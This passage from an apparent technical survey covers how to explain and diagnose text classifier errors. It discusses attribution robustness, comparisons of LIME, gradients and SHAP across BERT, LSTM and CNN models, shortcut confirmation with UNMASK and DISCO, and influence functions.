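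Bogaert and colleagues also asked 42 people to label the same excerpts and highlight their reasons. People agreed more than the classifiers did on the most important words, and were slightly more consistent on opinion than on news. In one opinion piece, they highlighted judgmental verbs such as "gausser" (mock), whereas the classifiers responded more to connectives such as "toutefois" (however). Sorting the classifiers' scores into four levels, like the ones people used, narrowed the gap between people and classifiers. Bogaert and colleagues caution that this may be partly because sorting creates ties, which can raise correlations.

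All 100 classifiers agreed on eight of the ten labels. They were most divided on an opinion piece, which 43 labelled correctly and 57 labelled as news. All 42 people recognised it as opinion.

The explanations of the wrong answers emphasised a quoted sentence, especially the verb "autorise" (authorises), and the verb that introduced the quotation. Those of the right answers emphasised "raison", from an expression meaning "to be right to", and the adjective "absurdes". The two groups of explanations shared almost no top words. The quotation plausibly caused the error by making the article look like news, while other words revealed the author's opinion.

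However, each explanation was for the label that the classifier predicted, so the explanations for the two groups measure different things. A classifier that predicted "news" may have responded to "raison" just as strongly as one that predicted "opinion", but responded even more strongly to the quotation. Explaining the difference between the opinion and news logits in all 100 classifiers would show whether "raison" had no effect on the wrong ones or was outweighed.

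### Small changes to the text

Rewording a text can also change its explanation. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) presents an automatic search for edits that change the explanation but not the predicted label. The search first sets each word's vector to zero in turn to find which words affect the explanation most. For each of these words, it tries 15 synonyms and keeps the one that changes the explanation most, provided the label stays the same. It stops when it has replaced a chosen share of the words, up to 40% in the experiments.

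The paper tests gradients, integrated gradients and attention on five datasets and six architectures, including BERT and RoBERTa. For comparison, it replaces random words with random synonyms. The deliberate edits lowered the correlation between the old and new explanations more than the random edits did for every dataset, model and method. Choosing the best synonym mattered more than choosing the best word to replace.

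No architecture clearly gave more robust explanations than the others with gradients or integrated gradients. Attention was somewhat more stable in transformers than in an LSTM, although BERT's later layers were more easily disturbed than its early ones. Edits designed for one classifier also affected the explanations of others, though less strongly. Even a fixed list of replacements, such as changing "good" to "decent", disturbed explanations more than random synonyms did.

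Many of these edits read badly, however. The fixed list also replaces "movie" with "cinematographic". The follow-up by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, has a language model suggest replacements that fit the context. It also relates the change in the explanation to the size of the edit:

k = (change in the explanation) / (change in the text)

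A separate language model can measure the change in the text as a difference in meaning, and k for a text is the largest value that any allowed edit reaches. In one example from the paper, a classifier labels the sentence "press the delete key" negative. Changing "press" to "hit" doesn't change the label, but the correlation between the explanations before and after the edit is −0.05, and k is 30. The older search changes "press" to "newspaper", which gives a correlation of 0.6 and a k of 1.1. The edit to "hit" is more worrying because most readers would say the two sentences mean the same thing.

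A correlation calculated from about five tokens is unreliable, though, because two unrelated sets of five scores often have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. A single example from such a short text is therefore weak evidence.

Ivankay and colleagues assume that similar texts with the same label should have similar explanations. This is generally reasonable, but it can fail when a text contains redundant words. Suppose a classifier needs only one of two insults to call a comment toxic, and integrated gradients gives each insult a score of 0.5. If someone replaces one insult with a rare synonym that the classifier does not recognise, the comment's meaning and label stay the same, but the other insult now produces the whole output and should score 1.

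The searches also look for the worst case, so their results are weak evidence of how much an explanation changes with an ordinary rewording. An investigator studying a mistake can test this by writing a few natural paraphrases that get the same wrong label and comparing their explanations. If "Muslim" has the highest score in all of them, it is more likely to have caused the mistake than a word that scores highest in only one.

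### Three tasks, three architectures and five properties

Atanasova and colleagues made the broadest comparison of explanation methods across tasks and architectures. Their classifiers were BERT, an LSTM and a CNN (an older type of network that detects patterns in short runs of words). They trained five of each, with different random seeds, on three tasks: deciding how two sentences are related, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and doing the same for tweets. They scored each explanation method on five properties.

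| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Human agreement | How highly the scores for the gold label rank the words that annotators marked |
| Confidence indication | How well the gap between the classes' scores predicts the classifier's confidence |
| Faithfulness | How fast performance falls as one masks the highest-scoring tokens |
| Consistency across models | Whether two models that process a text similarly get similar explanations |
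| Consistency across texts | Whether two texts that one model processes similarly get similar explanations |

Atanasova and colleagues compare two models' activations to measure how similarly the models process a text. They then use a rank correlation to check whether the explanations differ more when the activations differ more. Unlike the test by Zafar and colleagues, this one does not require two trained classifiers to have the same explanation. Even a faithful method need not give a perfect correlation, because activations can differ in ways that don't affect the output.

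The next table gives the average of the five properties, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better.

| Model and task | LIME | Gradient × input, L2 norm | Gradient × input, mean | Occlusion | Sampled Shapley values | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence pairs | 0.809 | 0.796 | 0.364 | 0.523 | 0.479 | 0.201 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.604 | 0.676 | 0.432 | 0.323 | 0.481 | 0.517 |
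| BERT, tweets | 0.553 | 0.754 | 0.307 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.185 |
| CNN, sentence pairs | 0.571 | 0.881 | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.460 | 0.209 |
| CNN, film reviews | 0.572 | 0.759 | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.648 | 0.468 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.681 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.630 | 0.384 |
| LSTM, sentence pairs | 0.759 | 0.820 | 0.432 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.166 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.233 | 0.685 | 0.481 | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.343 |
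| LSTM, tweets | 0.630 | 0.693 | 0.441 | 0.681 | 0.526 | 0.225 |

A gradient method came first or second in every row of the full comparison, which also included plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation. LIME came first twice, for BERT on sentence pairs and for the CNN on tweets. With BERT, LIME was slightly ahead of gradient × input (L2 norm) on sentence pairs but 0.20 behind on tweets.

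How researchers turned the gradient into a single score for each token often mattered more than which gradient method they chose. The L2 version of gradient × input multiplies each number in the token's vector by its gradient and takes the norm of the products, so the score has no sign. The mean version ranks tokens in the same order as the usual dot product, and it did far worse than the L2 version on BERT. The dot product also did poorly in the tests with planted shortcuts. In those tests, the best method differed between BERT and an LSTM.

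The averages are less useful for choosing a method to study errors because a fifth of their weight goes to confidence indication, and an investigator with access to the probabilities already knows the classifier's confidence. LIME, occlusion and Shapley values also have an advantage on confidence indication because they calculate their scores from changes in the output.

Faithfulness alone gives a clearer picture. The BERT figures below measure how much performance remains as masking proceeds, so lower is better.

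| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Random scores | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

LIME had the highest average score on sentence pairs by a narrow margin, but its faithfulness score was 11 points below that of gradient × input. On film reviews, only the plain gradient norm beat random scores. Its margin of 0.21 is no real advantage, because its results had a standard deviation of 9.16 across the five trained classifiers.

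### Why film reviews gave worse results

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that results were poor on film reviews because the reviews are long. They averaged 835 tokens, compared with 27 for the sentence pairs and 21 for the tweets. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so about 323 tokens of an average-length review do not fit. If annotators marked a word in that part, no explanation of BERT's prediction can include it.

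Long texts are also harder for the methods to explain. LIME has to separate the effects of hundreds of words instead of about 20, which takes more samples for the same precision. Occlusion's problem with redundant words gets worse in a review with many words of praise. The masking test becomes coarser because its first step masks 10% of the tokens, which is about 51 in a full-length input but only two in a typical tweet.

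Agreement with human annotators is also hard to compare across the tasks, because they marked about half the tokens in tweets but only 7% in film reviews. Random scores therefore reach an average precision of 0.573 on tweets and 0.079 on reviews. On BERT, the L2 version of gradient × input scored 0.774 on tweets and 0.193 on reviews. The review score is lower, but it is more than twice the random score, while the tweet score is only 35% above random.

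The tasks also differed in test set size, with only 199 film reviews compared with 2,748 tweets and 9,824 sentence pairs, so the results for reviews are noisier. The study by Neely and colleagues offers a somewhat cleaner comparison, because IMDb and SST-2 both involve the sentiment of film reviews but differ in length. On DistilBERT, the τ for LIME and integrated gradients was 0.29 on the short texts and 0.11 on the long ones, while on the BiLSTM it rose from 0.50 to 0.65. The effect of length on the consistency of explanations therefore seems to depend on the architecture.

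### Newer transformers on two tasks

In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa on IMDb reviews and, separately, on Twitter posts labelled as hate speech or not. They masked the five highest-scoring tokens and recorded the average change in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points.

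| Model | Reviews, SHAP | Reviews, attention | Posts, SHAP | Posts, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP beat attention in every case, and the four models ranked in the same order in every column. The attention scores were plain averages over the heads of the last layer. SHAP measures importance by masking tokens, which gives it an advantage in a test that masks tokens.

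Firmawan and Darnoto trained a separate classifier for each dataset, so their faithfulness results compare two tasks. They call this a study of domain shift, but that term normally means testing a classifier on a kind of text it was not trained on. They suggest that SHAP and attention did worse on hate speech because slang and implicit meaning spread the evidence over more words. Class imbalance is another possible reason, since only 5.8% of the posts were hate speech. A classifier that has learned this imbalance may still give "not hate" a high probability whichever words someone masks.

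The hate-speech results also need caution because the classifiers were 85% to 91% accurate, while always answering "not hate" would have been 94% accurate. Firmawan and Darnoto define consistency as the correlation between SHAP and attention on 50 neutral sentences, which should give one number per classifier. They report two, one for SHAP and one for attention, so it is unclear what the figures mean. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between architectures could partly reflect the random seed.

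### Separating real differences from noise

Suppose a BERT classifier and a RoBERTa classifier both wrongly label the same sentence as biased, and SHAP gives the word "illegal" a score of 0.30 for BERT and 0.10 for RoBERTa. The gap may mean that BERT relies more on the word, since the two models can rely on different shortcuts. But it could also come from SHAP's random sampling or from chance differences between the two training runs.

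Running SHAP several times on the same classifier and text shows how much of the gap between the BERT and RoBERTa scores is sampling noise. If BERT's score stays between 0.28 and 0.32, sampling noise cannot explain a gap of 0.20. Training several classifiers of each architecture then shows how much the score varies within an architecture. If it ranges from 0.05 to 0.35 in both, the original gap is not evidence that the architectures differ.

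When the explanation method is random, both kinds of variation affect the results. If an investigator explains each classifier r times and averages the scores, the variance of these averages is

V(averages) = V(classifiers) + V(runs) / r

Suppose the scores from repeated runs on one classifier have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the investigator averages four runs per classifier. Sampling noise then adds 0.10² / 4 = 0.0025 to the variance of the averages. If the averages for ten classifiers have a variance of 0.0100, about 0.0075 is left for real differences between the classifiers, or a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the variance of the averages is only about 0.0025, sampling noise could explain all of it. With a deterministic method such as layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance between runs, V(runs), is zero, so one run is enough.

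Variation between training runs is harder to classify, because whether it counts as noise depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why the deployed classifier made a mistake needs an explanation of that classifier. If a quotation affected its prediction, the explanation should show this, even if the quotation would not have affected classifiers from most other training runs. But a developer deciding whether to change the training data needs to know what usually happens across runs, because a single run could be unrepresentative.

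Retraining can also help explain a mistake without token scores. If all ten of ten training runs misclassify a text, the likely causes are the training data, the architecture, the text itself or a wrong gold label. If only one run gets it wrong, chance in training played a large part, and the text is probably close to the boundary between two labels. The French opinion piece that the 100 classifiers split 43 to 57 on is an extreme case. Changing the order of the training texts was enough to change its label, so no explanation of a single classifier could fully account for the error.

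It is practical to train a model of BERT's size five times, as Atanasova and colleagues did. A customer of a commercial service cannot retrain the classifier, so they can only measure how much an explanation varies between repeated runs and between rewordings of the text.

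## How can a suspected cause be confirmed?

A word that scores highly for a wrong label is only a suspected cause, even if the score stays the same from run to run. For example, nobody removed "biopsy" from the medical abstract wrongly labelled as neoplasms to see whether the label would change. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend collecting difficult texts, explaining the classifier's prediction for each one, looking for recurring words or patterns, and then editing the texts to see whether the output changes. *UNMASK* adds two statistical checks before the editing, which is the most laborious step.

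### From a suspicion to an edit

Suppose a toxicity classifier often flags harmless comments in which "Muslim" is the highest-scoring word. The investigator suspects that the classifier treats the word as a sign of toxicity, and can check whether it could have learned this from its training data, which in this invented example contains 10,000 comments.

| Training comments | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
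| With "Muslim" | 60 | 140 |
| Without "Muslim" | 740 | 9,060 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a toxic label with and without the word. Here it is (60/140) / (740/9,060), or about 5.2. A ratio of 1 would mean the word and the label are unrelated in the data.

The classifier may not have learned this link, so the next step is to check whether it labels harmless comments "toxic" more often when they contain the word. If it flags 15% of the harmless comments with "Muslim" and 3% of those without, the suspicion becomes stronger. But harmless comments about Muslims may mention violence more often than other harmless comments do, and the classifier may be reacting to that.

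An investigator can test whether a word contributed to a mistake by changing only that word and comparing the classifier's two outputs. For example, the investigator might replace "Muslim" with "Lutheran" in a comment wrongly labeled toxic. If the probability of "toxic" falls from 0.70 to 0.35, the word helped to cause that mistake. The average change over many comments shows whether the classifier makes this kind of mistake regularly.

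### Ten patterns in sentence pairs

*UNMASK* automates these checks for patterns that a language model finds in the training texts. Its main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. The language model, GPT-4o, read 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40 and proposed up to five patterns per batch, each as a rule written in Python. One rule checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never" or "didn't".

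After the researchers discarded faulty rules and merged similar ones, 172 of the 625 candidates remained. With three labels, this gives 516 possible links to test. If none were real, a 5% significance level would still produce about 26 false discoveries. *UNMASK* therefore corrects for the number of tests, requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeats each successful test on a held-out 30% of the pairs. The researchers kept the ten rules with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

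All ten rules passed the over-prediction check for both BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs so that a rule no longer applied but the correct label stayed the same. Each rule was run on its rewritten pairs to check that it no longer applied, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled those pairs without being shown the intended label.

For each edited pair, the researchers calculated the change in the probability of the label that the pattern signals:

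d = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

A pattern counted as confirmed if the average probability fell by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. The test statistic is the average of d divided by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of pairs. Because each original text is compared only with its edited version, differences between pairs do not affect the result. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

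| Pattern | Label it signals | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT, in points | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
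| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

In all three training runs, the edits confirmed the same nine of the ten patterns for BERT and the same six for RoBERTa. An investigator using only the over-prediction check would have concluded that both models relied on all ten.

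The pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 failed the test for both models. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it, although the conclusion is true in general. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, well over the required 3, and it failed only because the result was not statistically significant. With 27 pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. The average change was 0.316 standard deviations, which gives a test statistic of 0.316 × √27, or 1.6. With 188 pairs, as many as they had for another pattern, the same effect would give 4.3, easily passing. The result therefore leaves open whether BERT uses the pattern. There is better evidence that RoBERTa does not use three of BERT's patterns, because the average changes were below 3 points and there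 were 47 to 78 pairs for each.

### What else an edit can change

*UNMASK* usually removes several patterns from a text at once. In one example, the first sentence of a pair describes temples in Nepal, and the second denies that any of them take the pagoda form. GPT-4o deleted "all" twice from the first sentence and replaced "neither" and "no one knows" in the second with "cannot" and "unknown". These edits removed four patterns, any of which could be responsible if the probability of contradiction then falls. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the measured change as an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

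The same example shows how a rule can miss what it is meant to detect. "Cannot" is a negation word, but it is not among the 21 on the list, so the program counts the negation as removed. If BERT reacts to "cannot" as it does to "not", the edit will make a real shortcut look weaker than it is.

An edit can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 edited sentence pairs and found that 45 clearly kept their correct label. In the other five, GPT-4o had narrowed or softened the meaning, such as by changing "never" to "rarely". If 10% of edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a classifier without any shortcut correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 points on each, the average would fall by 8 points, about as much as BERT's measured change for negation words. The five pairs were borderline cases, so their real effect was probably smaller. RoBERTa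 received the same edits as BERT and hardly reacted to some of them, which suggests that changed labels do not explain all of BERT's change.

Another useful control is an equally large edit that leaves the pattern in place. The edited pairs came from the classifier's own training data, and their gold labels matched the label that the pattern signals, so the classifier could become less confident about them simply because the new wording is less familiar.

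Because of this choice of pairs, the results also show only that BERT generally relies on word overlap, not that overlap caused any particular misclassification. To establish the cause of a particular mistake, an investigator has to edit the misclassified text itself and see whether the prediction moves towards the gold label.

Finally, some shortcuts are hard to write as rules. The researchers name topic, style and uneven class sizes as examples. A rule can count exclamation marks, but it cannot reliably recognise a sarcastic tone.

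### When a confirmed pattern is legitimate

*UNMASK* found ten patterns in each of two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and the IMDB film reviews. Nearly all were lists of words such as "stupid" and "superb". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test with edits, but none passed. The average change in BERT's probability was 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB, based on a single training run.

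The researchers expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. They also write that the model has learned to ignore these words, but that does not follow from the result. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so other signs of it remained, and a classifier that uses "terrible" as evidence can reach the same label from those. The edits do show that BERT does not need these particular words, which is desirable.

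The toxicity results are harder to interpret. *UNMASK* confirmed ten patterns in CivilComments, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, at 67 points for BERT. Yet insults are good evidence of toxicity, just as "terrible" is good evidence of a negative review. An edit can confirm that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether that dependence is justified.

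The joint edits could also inflate the effect of identity terms. If a comment contains both "Muslim" and "idiot" and the edit removes both, the whole change counts towards each pattern. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on the toxicity data, removing one pattern at a time and keeping the others. For BERT, every pattern still passed except interjections (p = 0.068), leaving nine of the ten.

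### Whether a repair supports the diagnosis

Another way to test a suspected shortcut is to train the classifier not to use it. If the suspicion is right, the classifier should improve most on texts where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *UNMASK* reuses its rules for this, so nobody has to label the affected texts by hand.

For sentence pairs, the test was HANS, where the second sentence in each pair uses only words from the first. Half of the second sentences follow from the first, so always answering "entailment" gives 50% accuracy. During training, the most successful repair combined the main classifier with a small model whose only input is which rules apply, so the main classifier gains less from examples that the rules can already solve. The method also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

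For toxicity, the researchers retrained only the classifier's final layer, using data where each pattern was equally common with both labels. They then measured its accuracy on the worst-performing of 16 groups. Each group contained either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one of eight identities.

| Test | Ordinary training | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, BERT | 52.41% | 64.99% |
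| HANS, RoBERTa | 74.48% | 78.56% |
| CivilComments, worst group, BERT | 58.97% | 71.84% |
| CivilComments, worst group, RoBERTa | 55.66% | 72.12% |

The gain of 12.58 points on HANS supports the diagnosis that BERT relied on overlap, but BERT still made many mistakes on that dataset. On pairs where the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first but does not follow from it, accuracy rose only from 1% to 19%. On CivilComments, BERT's 71.84% is slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with hand-labelled groups. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (1.94 points), so the two approaches are about equally good. The repair lowered BERT's average accuracy by 1.6 points.

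These gains are weaker evidence that the confirmation step itself helps. When the researchers repaired BERT with all ten toxicity patterns instead of the nine that passed the stricter test, worst-group accuracy was 70.67%, a difference that is also within the variation between runs. The statistical checks may account for most of the gains.

A classifier can also become less sensitive to the edits without becoming much more accurate. On sentence pairs, one repair method reduced the effect of the edits on BERT by 62% and raised its accuracy on HANS to 57%. Another reduced the effect by only 52% on average but raised accuracy to 64%.

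### Keeping the phrase and changing its context

Removing a pattern that causes a prediction may not change the label if the text contains another pattern with the same effect, such as when a text contains both "Muslim" and "gay" and either word is enough for a toxic label. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) instead keep a phrase, place it in other contexts, and check whether the classifier still predicts the same label.

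DISCO first collects phrases that occur often in the training data, then measures how strongly each phrase s goes with a predicted label y:

NPMI(s, y) = log[ P(y | s) / P(y) ] / −log P(s, y)

The score is 1 if the phrase and the label always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of reviews, and the classifier labels 90% of those negative, compared with 50% of all reviews. The score is then log(0.9/0.5) / −log(0.018), or about 0.15.

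DISCO inserts each high-scoring phrase into neutral contexts from the training data, where the classifier gives each of the two labels a probability close to 0.5. If the average probability of the label is then above 0.7, the phrase and label become a rule. For a BERT model trained on film reviews, one rule was that "because he's" leads to a negative label.

This check removed 50 of 67 candidates on SST-2, but only 3 of 130 on MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short documents. It may be too lenient, because a neutral context favours neither label, so even a phrase with a weak effect can decide the prediction. The same phrase might make no difference in an ordinary review full of praise. The new texts are also often ungrammatical, because DISCO joins the phrase and the context without rewriting either.

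Zhang and colleagues also planted phrases in the training data. When 80% of the texts contained a planted phrase and 90% of those texts had the same label, DISCO found all the planted phrases on three of four datasets, with SST-2 the exception. Detection depended more on how strongly a phrase was linked to the label than on how many texts contained it.

Like *UNMASK*, DISCO does not determine whether a rule is a legitimate reason. Four machine-learning developers judged this separately. They agreed completely about the MultiRC rules, but their agreement was no better than chance on the rules for an LSTM trained on SST-2, which included the very short pattern "n't".

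Editing the original text and inserting suspected words into neutral text can miss different causes. Inserting "gay" and "Muslim" separately into neutral comments would show that either word alone is enough to cause the error. But if the classifier misreads "hardly" only next to "funny", inserting "hardly" into a neutral text may have little effect, and editing the original text works better.

The result also depends on the kind of edit. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested BERT on 100 film reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "8/10". Removing the rating changed the predicted label in 9% of reviews, while reversing it, for example from 1 to 9, changed the label in 34%. Without the rating, the classifier could usually reach the same answer from the rest of the review. A reversed rating contradicts the rest of the review, so it shows how much weight the classifier gives the rating.

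### Automatic checks for implausible reasons

A classifier can also be right for a bad reason, and the same reason may cause mistakes later. Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, describe a BERT model that correctly labelled an Amazon review negative, although LIME gave the highest scores to words such as "back", "anything" and "through". Removing some of these words changed the label to positive, and adding them to a positive review changed its label to negative, so they passed both the removal and insertion tests for these two reviews.

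Their method, TOKI, looks for such predictions automatically. It explains the classifier's correct predictions on the training data, groups the important words by meaning, and keeps the groups closest to the name of the class as keywords. For a new prediction, it labels each important word as related to the class if the most similar word it has already seen is a keyword, and as unrelated otherwise. The prediction counts as trustworthy if the related words' total score is at least as high as that of the unrelated words.

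Tung and colleagues compared TOKI with human judgments of about 8,000 predictions. On the 245 annotated for the study, TOKI accepted 94% of the trustworthy predictions and caught 14 of the 19 untrustworthy ones. A rule that rejected predictions with confidence below 0.9 caught only two of the 19, so high confidence is poor evidence that a prediction is based on good reasons.

TOKI measures whether the reasons for a prediction are plausible, so it can identify possible causes of an error but not confirm them. It also assumes that the explanation is faithful. Tung and colleagues apply it only to correct predictions, and its results would be hard to interpret for errors. If a classifier wrongly labels an abstract as neoplasms because of the word "tumor", TOKI would probably classify the prediction as trustworthy, since the word fits the class.

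### Tracing an error to training texts

An edit can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not which training texts taught it to. Training data attribution addresses this by scoring each training text for its effect on a prediction. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual definition:

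τ(z, x) = L(x; model trained without z) − L(x; model trained on everything)

Here z is a training text with its label, x is the text to explain, and L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the chosen label a low probability. If removing z raises the loss, z supported that label.

Computing this exactly means retraining the classifier once for every training text. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents influence functions as a practical alternative. They estimate what would happen if one training text counted slightly more or less. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied them to BERT, with the score

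I(z, x) = ∇L(x, ŷ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights, not the token vectors, and ŷ is the predicted label. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which accounts for how the weights interact. If H is ignored, the score is the dot product of the two gradients. For example, in a model with two weights, suppose the text being explained has gradient (2, −1). A training text with gradient (3, 0) then scores 6 and supports the prediction, while a training text with gradient (−1, 2) scores −4 and opposes it. For a misclassified text, the investigator can also compute the scores for the gold label.

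This requires the weights, the gradients and the labelled training texts, which is more access than any token-scoring method needs. It is also slow. Han and colleagues took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to score 10,000 training texts for a single prediction, even though they had trained only the last 4 of BERT's 12 layers. The similarity ranking that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used is a substitute that needs less computation.

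The theory guarantees accurate estimates only for models much simpler than BERT, so Han and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining BERT. They removed 10% of the training texts at a time and measured how much BERT's confidence in its original prediction changed.

| Texts removed | Sentiment, in points | Sentence pairs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Most opposed | +0.17 | +2.01 |
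| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The scores identified texts that supported the prediction, but removing opposing texts had little effect. Since 10% is 1,000 texts, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether any single text's score is accurate.

### Causes that token scores miss

On sentiment, the influential training texts tended to contain the words that gradient × input scored highly in the explained text. On sentence pairs, the two methods gave different results. In an example from Han and colleagues, the first sentence is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the second reverses it. No single word explains what BERT is doing, but in nearly all of the most influential training pairs the two sentences share many words, and a reader can spot this overlap by looking at several pairs together.

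Pezeshkpour and colleagues summarise which approach can reveal four shortcuts of this kind.

| Shortcut | Token scores in the explained text | Influential training texts | Highlighted words in those training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in film reviews | Yes | No | Yes |
| Punctuation in abusive posts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Word overlap in sentence pairs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Questions of the form "is X the same as Y?" | No | Yes | Yes |

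Whole training texts help little with ratings because a reader has to notice one number in a long review. Integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 78% of reviews, while the best combination of training texts and word highlights did so in 99%.

A pattern in the influential texts can suggest a cause but does not confirm it. Han and colleagues measured how strongly word overlap was concentrated in the most influential training pairs, whether those pairs supported or opposed the prediction. On HANS, the concentration was almost the same when BERT predicted entailment (0.00328) as when it did not (0.00330), so it cannot explain why BERT used the shortcut in one case and not the other. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the method may have partly selected training pairs that looked similar. Han and colleagues call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient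 evidence that the model used the shortcut.

Influence scores are better suited to finding wrong labels in the training data, which token scores can hardly detect. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) trained image classifiers after deliberately changing some labels. All ten of the most harmful training images for one misclassified handwritten digit had changed labels, compared with only three of ten for one chest X-ray. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) sets up a similar test for text by flipping 20% of the labels in five tasks, fine-tuning RoBERTa, and measuring how often a mislabelled text scores higher than a correctly labelled one. A person still has to read the highest-scoring texts, but this is much faster than rechecking the whole dataset.

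### How far to trust influence scores

Different methods can identify different training texts as the cause of a mistake. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or the words that two texts share. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, and their agreement varied by task but was similar across models. A similarity score that takes less compute than influence functions may therefore not measure the same thing.

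The estimates can also differ from what happens in practice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of large language models in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the scores did identify examples that made a language model's behaviour better or worse after training, but the researchers could not work out what those examples had in common. The most influential examples also differed between models.

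It is hard to confirm that a particular training text caused a mistake, partly because one text rarely matters much. Retraining with a different random seed can change a prediction more than removing a single text does, so *f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a hypothesis test that allows for this randomness. Practitioners also seem to prefer explanations that point to groups of training examples rather than single ones. Nguyen and colleagues found this general preference when they interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers.

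Groups are also easier to test. In the invented toxicity data, 60 toxic training comments contained "Muslim". The investigator could retrain the classifier several times without them, and several times without 60 randomly chosen toxic comments. If false alarms on harmless comments about Muslims become rarer only in the first case, the classifier probably learned the shortcut from those 60 comments.

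## Do explanations help people find and repair faults?

Removing the 60 toxic comments about Muslims from the training data could repair the classifier as well as confirm the cause of its mistakes. But first someone has to notice the fault and decide what to change. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe this work as a loop in which people look at explanations and give feedback on them, and developers use the feedback to update the model.

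Ribeiro and colleagues used explanations to repair their classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism. Crowd workers saw LIME explanations for ten predictions and marked words that should not affect the classification. The researchers deleted those words from the training texts and retrained the classifier. They did this three times, and the classifier generalised better after every round.

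Deleting words from the training data works with any classifier. In simpler models, people can also change a word's weight directly. With a transformer, developers can change the training or switch off parts of the network. Only two of the 15 studies in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni repaired BERT or RoBERTa. Four of the 15 simulated the human feedback.

Correcting individual predictions can make a classifier worse overall. Deleting a word such as "biopsy" because it causes errors on a few abstracts could remove a cue that is usually right. According to the survey, people also tend to correct only the few words that differ most from their expectations, and those without technical training are bad at adjusting numerical scores.

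### Switching off learned features

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people to judge what a classifier had learned instead of its individual predictions. The classifiers they tested were CNNs that represent each text by 30 numbers, or features, just before the final layer. FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation to identify the phrases that activate each feature, and shows them as a word cloud. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

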